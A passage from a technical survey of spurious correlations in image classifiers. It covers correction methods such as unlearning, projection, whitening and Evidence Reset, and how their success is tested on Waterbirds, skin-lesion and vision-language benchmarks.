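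In a collection with equal numbers of water and land backgrounds, where 95% of the birds on each match their background, a classifier whose features contain no trace of the background cannot exceed 55% accuracy. It would answer "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds. If it does so for half of the images on each, then out of every 100 water images it can be right about at most 50 of the 95 waterbirds and all 5 landbirds. The same limit applies to the land images, and no other proportion gives higher overall accuracy. In Decoy-MNIST, the shade of the square determines the digit, so features with no trace of the shade would contain no trace of the digit either.

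In practice, unlearning does not completely erase the cue, and a constant in the loss function determines how much useful information the network loses. The developer can avoid losing useful information by erasing the cue using images in which it is independent of the label.

Linear projection raises the same problem in a simpler form. It looks for a direction v in the features that represents the cue and removes it:

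x′ = x − (v · x)v,

where v has length 1. *SAGE* (2025) describes a related method for networks that link images and text. It uses text descriptions of the cue to guess which images contain it, then removes the cue's influence from the image features.

The choice of images for finding v matters a great deal. Let the core feature c and the cue s each be 1 or −1, and let them agree in 95% of the images. A simple way to find v is to compare the average features of images with s = 1 and s = −1. These averages are (0.9, 1) and (−0.9, −1), so the direction between them contains nearly as much of the core feature as of the cue. Removing it leaves a multiple of

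c − 0.9s.

The value left after the projection is only 0.1 or −0.1 in the 95% of images where the cue is right, so a little noise makes most of them unrecognisable. With balanced images, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the projection removes only the cue.

### Camera traces in pretrained encoders

Most developers now start from a pretrained encoder, a network that supplies general image features, and fit a classifier to its output. The classifier inherits whatever cues the encoder learned. Stojnić and colleagues found that widely used encoders carry traces of JPEG compression, resizing and the camera, which come from correlations in the pretraining images. For example, among web images with camera records, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

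Compression correlates more strongly with category in the 21,000-category version of ImageNet than in the thousand-category version, and encoders pretrained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression traces. Pretraining on more images can therefore add a spurious cue as well as useful features.

The traces are easy to read from the early layers of all the networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, they became harder to read in the later layers. When the correlation was artificially strengthened, they instead became easier to read through to the last layer. Sensitivity to resizing also increased, although resizing had no added correlation with the categories.

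A linear map trained adversarially on top of a finished encoder reduced this sensitivity. One part of its loss kept the new features close to the old ones, another pushed apart the features of images with the same compression, and a third made the compression hard to predict from them. The researchers recompressed the images themselves, so they could vary compression independently of category, which avoids the conflict described above. Category accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and the encoders also became less sensitive to traces that the map was not trained to remove.

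Changing the colours of training images, blurring them and converting them to greyscale had a similar effect, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. The linear map sometimes lowered accuracy on such unusual images for encoders that were not very sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2.

### Whitening before the linear layer

Training a linear layer also favours features that vary a lot, because small weights are enough to use them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect by whitening the features, which doesn't require knowing what the cue is. Whitening centres the features, rotates them into uncorrelated directions, and rescales each direction to the same variance.

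Let λ_k be the variance of direction k, and v_k the weight it would need if its variance were 1. The max-margin classifier, which training approaches, minimises

Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

while giving every image a margin of at least 1. A direction with 100 times the variance costs only a hundredth as much to use. After whitening, every λ_k is 1 and this discount is gone. In the two-weight model used earlier, the cue of size 3 would lose the advantage of its size.

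On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear layer by 13.5 percentage points without group labels. The validation images had the same correlation as the training images, so the gain did not depend on a balanced validation set. Whitening also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but not on a collection of sentence pairs. It also improved last-layer retraining on Waterbirds but made no significant difference to it on CelebA.

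A theorem by Holstege and colleagues also shows what whitening leaves in place. In their artificial data, the core feature and the cue are equally noisy, with noise variance σ² relative to the signal, and ρ is the correlation between cue and label. With more noise features than images, the contributions to the score approach

core: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²), cue: ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²).

The size of the cue does not appear in either formula. If ρ is 0.8 and σ² is 0.01, the core feature contributes 0.97 and the cue 0.02, so the classifier almost ignores the cue. If σ² is 0.5, the contributions are 0.53 and 0.25. When the core feature is hard to read, the cue adds information, and whitening does not stop the classifier from using it.

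Whitening also assumes that the cue varies most. If the images differ mainly in the lesion, whitening would remove an advantage of the core feature. When there are about as many features as images, whitening can inflate directions that contain only noise, so the researchers use a corrected estimate of the variances.

### Backgrounds and larger pretraining

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and can classify birds without training on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. This 18-point gap is not much smaller than the 24-point gap for the ordinarily trained network of Le and colleagues, although CLIP was not trained on a dataset with a 95% correlation.

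*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP variants were consistently better at telling real members of a class from misleading images.

CounterAnimal is a collection of unedited animal photographs in two parts, one with common backgrounds and one with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass (*SwordBench*, 2026). CLIP models are much less accurate on the second part. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that the gap persists after the background has been replaced with grey, so some of the animals must be harder to recognise for other reasons. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise warns that a drop in accuracy does not prove reliance on the background.

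Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for these models from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers selected the errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, such as saying that a person walking with ski poles was skiing. The researchers then generated images with and without each cue and kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

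None of the 15 models tested reached the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original 124 questions. On the generated images with the cue, the best model scored 51.5%, while the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. These gaps overstate how often cues cause errors, because the researchers selected questions that mislead such models, and the 124 questions are only about 0.2% of the 55,911 they started from. But the results show that models still rely on many such cues after large and varied pretraining. Increasing model size did not reliably help, since the Llama model with 90 billion parameters did worse than the one with 11 billion.

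Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the generated images from 42.9% to 58.1%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on generated images raised its accuracy on questions with unfamiliar cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the models depend on shortcuts to perform well. The drop may also have occurred because the model learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was always wrong in the fine-tuning images but is usually right elsewhere.

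Tests from 2026 show similar results, though the most detailed one concerns counting. *CounterCount* (2026) compares normal images with altered ones whose correct counts differ from what a model would normally predict. Average accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Larger models did better within most open-weight families, but even the best scored far lower on altered images than on normal ones. For backgrounds, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes associations between objects and scenes as an important cause of models reporting objects that are not there.

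Larger pretraining has improved the core features and, at least in CLIP, reduced the influence of spurious cues. That influence remains because web images contain the same associations between animals and habitats that Waterbirds imitates.

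## Testing whether a correction worked

Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether a network still uses the spurious cue after a correction, because the test images usually contain the same correlation as the training images.

### Why ordinary accuracy misleads

Suppose the cue is right in 95% of the test images. A network that relies on it classifies 99% of those images correctly, but only 60% of the others. A corrected network classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. The network that relies on the cue has an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%, about two points higher than the corrected one. If the cue were right in only half of the images, it would score 79.5%, and the corrected network would still score 95%. With these numbers, the network that relies on the cue scores higher whenever the cue is right in more than about 90% of the images.

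A successful correction can lower ordinary accuracy, but so can one that makes the network worse at everything. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) make both points in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* and warn that aiming for lower accuracy would only produce trivial solutions. More direct tests either compare groups or change the cue and record the effect on the predictions.

### Comparing groups, erasing the cue and swapping it

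Group accuracy shows which groups a network classifies poorly, but not the cause. Benign lesions without a patch seem harder to classify for other reasons too, so a gap between the groups could remain even if the network no longer used the patch. Two networks with the same group accuracy can also depend on the patch to different degrees.

Heo and colleagues faced this problem with two of their skin-lesion networks. One was trained with PGD, which searches for the most harmful change to the masked pixels, and the other with IBP, which calculates bounds for all permitted changes. The two networks had almost equal worst-group accuracy. To tell them apart, the researchers took benign test images that contained a patch and covered the patch with a mean colour that resembled skin. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

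| Training | Benign, with patch | Same images, patch covered | Benign, never had a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.0% ± 0.3 | 62.2% ± 17.0 | 65.4% ± 5.4 |
| IBP | 98.5% ± 1.0 | 81.6% ± 16.5 | 68.4% ± 3.4 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 99.6% ± 0.2 | 82.5% ± 9.5 | 66.6% ± 3.1 |

The PGD network lost 37 points when the patch was covered, and the IBP network lost 17. Heo and colleagues explain that erasing a patch is a large change, and that PGD may have missed the worst changes of this size during training. But the results varied so much between runs that the 19-point difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The comparison also doesn't include a network trained in the ordinary way, so it doesn't show how much either correction helped.

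Pasting a cue into other images can make a network seem more dependent on it than erasing the cue does. Nauta and colleagues' ordinary network lost 21 points when they erased the patch from benign images, but about 70 when they pasted patches into malignant ones, partly because patches were unfamiliar there. Pasting also tests for missed cancers, the more dangerous error.

### Noise inside and outside the mask

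Relative core sensitivity (RCS) compares a network's response to noise in two parts of the image. Let a_C be its accuracy with noise everywhere except on the core region, and a_S its accuracy with noise everywhere except on the spurious region. With ā as the average of the two,

RCS = 100 × (a_C − a_S) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

A network that relies on the core region should have a high a_C and a low a_S. The denominator is the largest possible difference between the two, given their average. If a_C is 90% and a_S is 60%, the average is 75% and the difference could be at most 50 points, so RCS is 100 × 0.3/0.5 = 60. The best possible score is 100, and a negative score means that noise on the spurious region lowers accuracy more than noise on the core region does.

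Heo and colleagues calculated RCS for photographs from six ImageNet classes:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 52.5 |
| PGD | 93.8% | 58.7 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 94.6% | 65.0 |

The uncorrected network has the highest accuracy and the lowest RCS. The network trained with the gradient penalty also has a higher RCS than the one trained ordinarily, even though it was less accurate when the researchers put stronger noise on the spurious regions. RCS measures only the balance between the two regions, so a network can improve its score while getting worse at the task.

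The score is also unstable when both accuracies are high. If a_C is 100% and a_S is 99%, RCS is 100, although the network barely responds to noise anywhere. On a test set of 150 images, a network with 144 correct answers for a_C and 135 for a_S would have an RCS of 43. One more correct answer for a_C would raise the score by 7 points to 50, and that increase is larger than the difference between the gradient penalty and PGD in the table.

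Adding independent noise to each pixel can also fail to reveal that a network relies on a colour cue. Over a region of 100 by 100 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 changes the average colour by only about 0.0025. If a network relied on the background's overall colour, its output would hardly change.

### What replaces the background

For the leaf images, Heo and colleagues replaced the background with the average pixel value of the training set. This removes the information the agar gave about the disease, but it also gives every test image the same background. A network that still responds to backgrounds can pass such a test if that one colour happens not to cause errors.

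Their results changed when the background contained random noise instead of the average colour. Combining the gradient penalty with PGD worked better than the penalty alone with the average colour, but slightly worse with weak noise. The ordinary network's accuracy in its worse class was 54.8% with the average colour, 43.5% with weak noise and 22.0% with the strongest noise. Testing with only one background replacement can therefore be misleading.

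Bissoto and colleagues replaced each pixel outside the lesion with the pixel at the same position in the average training image, rather than with an average colour. They did this in both training and test images, so the network had trained on the new background. The AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815. The drop could come from removing spurious cues or from removing useful information in the surrounding skin, and the experiment can't separate the two.

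Even a uniform background did not remove all information from outside the lesion. When the researchers also hid the lesion under a black box, the images differed only in the size, shape and position of the box. The AUC was still 0.670 with ordinary boxes and 0.598 with boxes that covered at least 70% of the picture. These values are close to the 0.715 and 0.622 that Bolelli and colleagues obtained from the size of such boxes alone. The AUC had been about 0.10 to 0.11 higher with the original surroundings visible, so the surroundings apparently also contributed.

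### Clean saliency maps and cues that spread

A saliency map that highlights only the object is weak evidence that a correction worked, particularly when the correction trained the network to produce such a map. The gradient penalty reduces input gradients inside the mask, and many saliency maps display these gradients. Heo and colleagues made maps for the leaf images by averaging gradients over noisy copies of each image. The maps for the network trained with the gradient penalty highlighted only pixels on the leaf. Yet the network's accuracy fell as the noise in the background grew stronger, so the background still affected its predictions.

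Maps made from a network's later layers have a further weakness, because information about a cue spreads to other locations as it passes through the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this in a study from November 2026. They ran the same network on an image x and on a copy x′ without the cue. At one layer, they then took the internal values at the cue's location from the second run and put them into the first. If z is the score of the predicted class and z_l the score after this replacement at layer l, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

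W_l = (z(x) − z_l) / (z(x) − z(x′)).

W_l is 1 when the replacement undoes the whole effect and 0 when it changes nothing. In 86% to 93% of cases, W_l became small at some depth and stayed small for several layers. The median depth at which this happened was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. From that depth on, information elsewhere in the network was enough to maintain the prediction.

The phrase "after they are removed" in the study's subtitle means that classifiers keep using cues after they are removed inside the network, not after someone erases them from the photograph. The result suggests caution when testing a correction with methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the last convolutional layer.

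Wang and Lu propose a correction called Evidence Reset. For each image, it chooses a layer and replaces the values at the cue's location before the cue's effect has spread too far. They compared it with other corrections on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset with two cues, the background and an object near the car. They measured worst-group accuracy and how much the predictions still differed from those for images without the cue.

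| Correction | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, remaining influence | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

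On Waterbirds, group DRO and the reset at a fixed layer have almost the same worst-group accuracy, but the cue's remaining influence is very different. A network can apparently classify most images in every group correctly while the cue still changes its confidence.

The influence figures favour Evidence Reset, because its training loss rewards predictions that match those for the image without the cue. The scale is also unclear for the other methods, because by the stated definition an uncorrected network should have a remaining influence of exactly 1, not 0.89 or 0.92.

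### Choosing settings without clean images

Developers normally choose a correction's settings by accuracy on validation images, which favours networks that rely on the cue if those images contain it.

Ross and colleagues suggest a way to choose the gradient penalty's weight, λ₁, without using validation accuracy. The developer increases λ₁ until the penalty term is about as large as the cross-entropy term. With ten digit classes, an untrained network's cross-entropy is about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 per image. If the penalty before weighting averages 0.0023 per image, λ₁ should be about 1,000. On the corner-square digits, this choice fell in the range with the highest test accuracy. A tenfold error in λ₁ made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

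Accuracy on the half-image digits was more sensitive to the choice of λ₁. In one set of experiments by Heo and colleagues, the gradient penalty gave 39.2% accuracy with λ₁ = 5, 64.1% with λ₁ = 10 and 49.1% with λ₁ = 20. A rule that is accurate only to within a factor of ten could easily miss the best value. The researchers did not need such a rule, because their validation images had randomised colours.

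The rule also applies only to penalties. For IBP, Heo and colleagues usually chose the largest range of pixel changes at which training still converged. This method doesn't require clean images either. A developer can also create counterexamples by pasting the cue into validation images, but must then check that the chosen network isn't just responding to traces of the editing.

### When there is more than one cue

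Removing one cue can make a network rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two separate cues. Researchers can correct for one cue and test whether the network relies on the other.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a core feature of size 1 and two cues of size 3 all predict the label correctly in every training image. The max-margin classifier weights each feature in proportion to its size, so the core feature contributes 1/19 of the margin and each cue contributes 9/19. If a correction removes the first cue, the core feature's share rises to 1/10 and the second cue's share rises to 9/10.

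On a test image in which only the second cue is wrong, the original model's margin is (1 + 9 − 9)/19 = 0.05, so its answer is right. The corrected model's margin is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so its answer is wrong. The correction would have looked completely successful in a test that varied only the first cue.

Skin photographs contain many possible cues at once. Bissoto and colleagues marked seven kinds of artefact by hand in 2,594 ISIC images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Each artefact can be present or absent, so with two diagnoses there are 256 possible groups, with about ten images per group on average. Measuring accuracy separately in each group is therefore impractical.

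One test used "trap" sets, in which the artefacts correlate strongly with malignancy in the training images and in the opposite direction in the test images. Another used an atlas for training dermatologists, which contains dermoscopic pictures and ordinary clinical photographs. One correction replaced the background with the average image. The other used gradient reversal to make the network unlearn all seven artefacts. The table gives the AUC for a ResNet-18.

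| Training | Trap test set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | Not reported |
| Unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Here too, the results depend on the test. Replacing the background worked best on the trap set but slightly lowered the AUC on the atlas. It also can't remove the hair, gel bubbles and rulers that often lie on top of the lesion. Unlearning helped on the atlas but was hardly better than guessing on the trap set, and it did not improve when the researchers used a much larger set of 25,331 images.

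In the original ISIC images, each artefact correlated only modestly with malignancy. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that networks may combine many weak cues, but think the main cues are more likely to be subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If so, correcting for a list of visible artefacts will leave the most important cues in place.

### Comparing corrections when images are scarce

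Researchers usually test their own correction on data that suits it. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections on the same networks under deliberately difficult conditions. They used four datasets in two versions each:

- synthetic squares, with the brightness of the background as the cue
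- smiling faces, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue
- blond hair, with gender as the cue
- tissue samples, with the colouring typical of a hospital as the cue

In one version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the second version, it matched in 98% of the images of one class and half of the images of the other. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare group contained eight training images and two validation images. The ninth task used microscope pictures of ovarian follicles in their natural proportions, with the follicle's size as the cue for its stage of growth. All networks were ResNet-18s without pretraining.

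Besides last-layer retraining and group DRO, the study included three methods that build on explanations of the network. P-ClArC finds a direction v in the features that separates images with and without the cue. It uses images of a single class, which keeps the label from influencing v, and then gives every image the same value along v. RR-ClArC applies the idea of the gradient penalty to this direction, adding the term

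λ(∇f · v)²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the features.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses a diffusion model to change each image just enough to reverse the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

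The table shows averages over the nine tasks, with correct group labels supplied to the methods that need them. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Correction | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Tasks with the best average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
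| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

CFKD did best overall, but it failed on one version of the tissue samples. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the generated images and found no explanation for the failure. Judging such images takes expert knowledge of tissue. CFKD also needed the most computation.

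The comparison favoured CFKD in some respects. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. CFKD used a network trained on balanced data as its teacher, in place of a human expert, while the other methods had no access to such data. Group DRO started from networks that had already fitted most of their training images, so it had little loss left to reduce.

Last-layer retraining was at a similar disadvantage. It normally uses separate images, but on most tasks here it had to reuse 32 training images, and the networks usually classified all of them correctly already. Delzer and Bender also adjusted the existing final layer, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had fitted a new one. In Wang and Lu's comparison, which used pretrained networks and many more images, the same method reached 89.8% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. The ranking therefore applies to small datasets without pretraining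 and may not hold elsewhere.

Finding the groups automatically caused further problems. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which sorts saliency maps into clusters, but obtained usable labels for only five of the nine tasks, and even then they mostly had to draw the clusters by hand. In one rare group of the smiling faces, only 20% of the labels were correct. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

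SpRAy also grouped images by cues the researchers had not planned. Some tissue samples had a black bar across them, and in this small selection all of those samples were healthy. Small datasets can thus acquire new spurious cues by chance.

Choosing settings was just as unreliable. With two validation images in a rare group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A poor network that classifies images in the rare group correctly 40% of the time has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both right. Networks with different settings make similar errors, so the real risk is lower, but it still grows with the number of settings a developer tries.

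In one version of the blond-hair task, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when it removed the cue at layer 1, but best on the test images when it removed the cue at layer 6. RR-ClArC has more settings and was more sensitive to them. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had few settings to choose, so a lucky result was less likely.

The methods also differ in whether they can work with missing groups. Delzer and Bender point out that P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need at least one class that contains images both with and without the cue. ISIC meets this condition because only about half of its benign images have a patch, but Decoy-MNIST doesn't because every 3 has the same shade of square. Of the five methods, only CFKD could be used on Decoy-MNIST, and its diffusion model would have to draw a 3 beside a shade that never appeared with a 3 in training.
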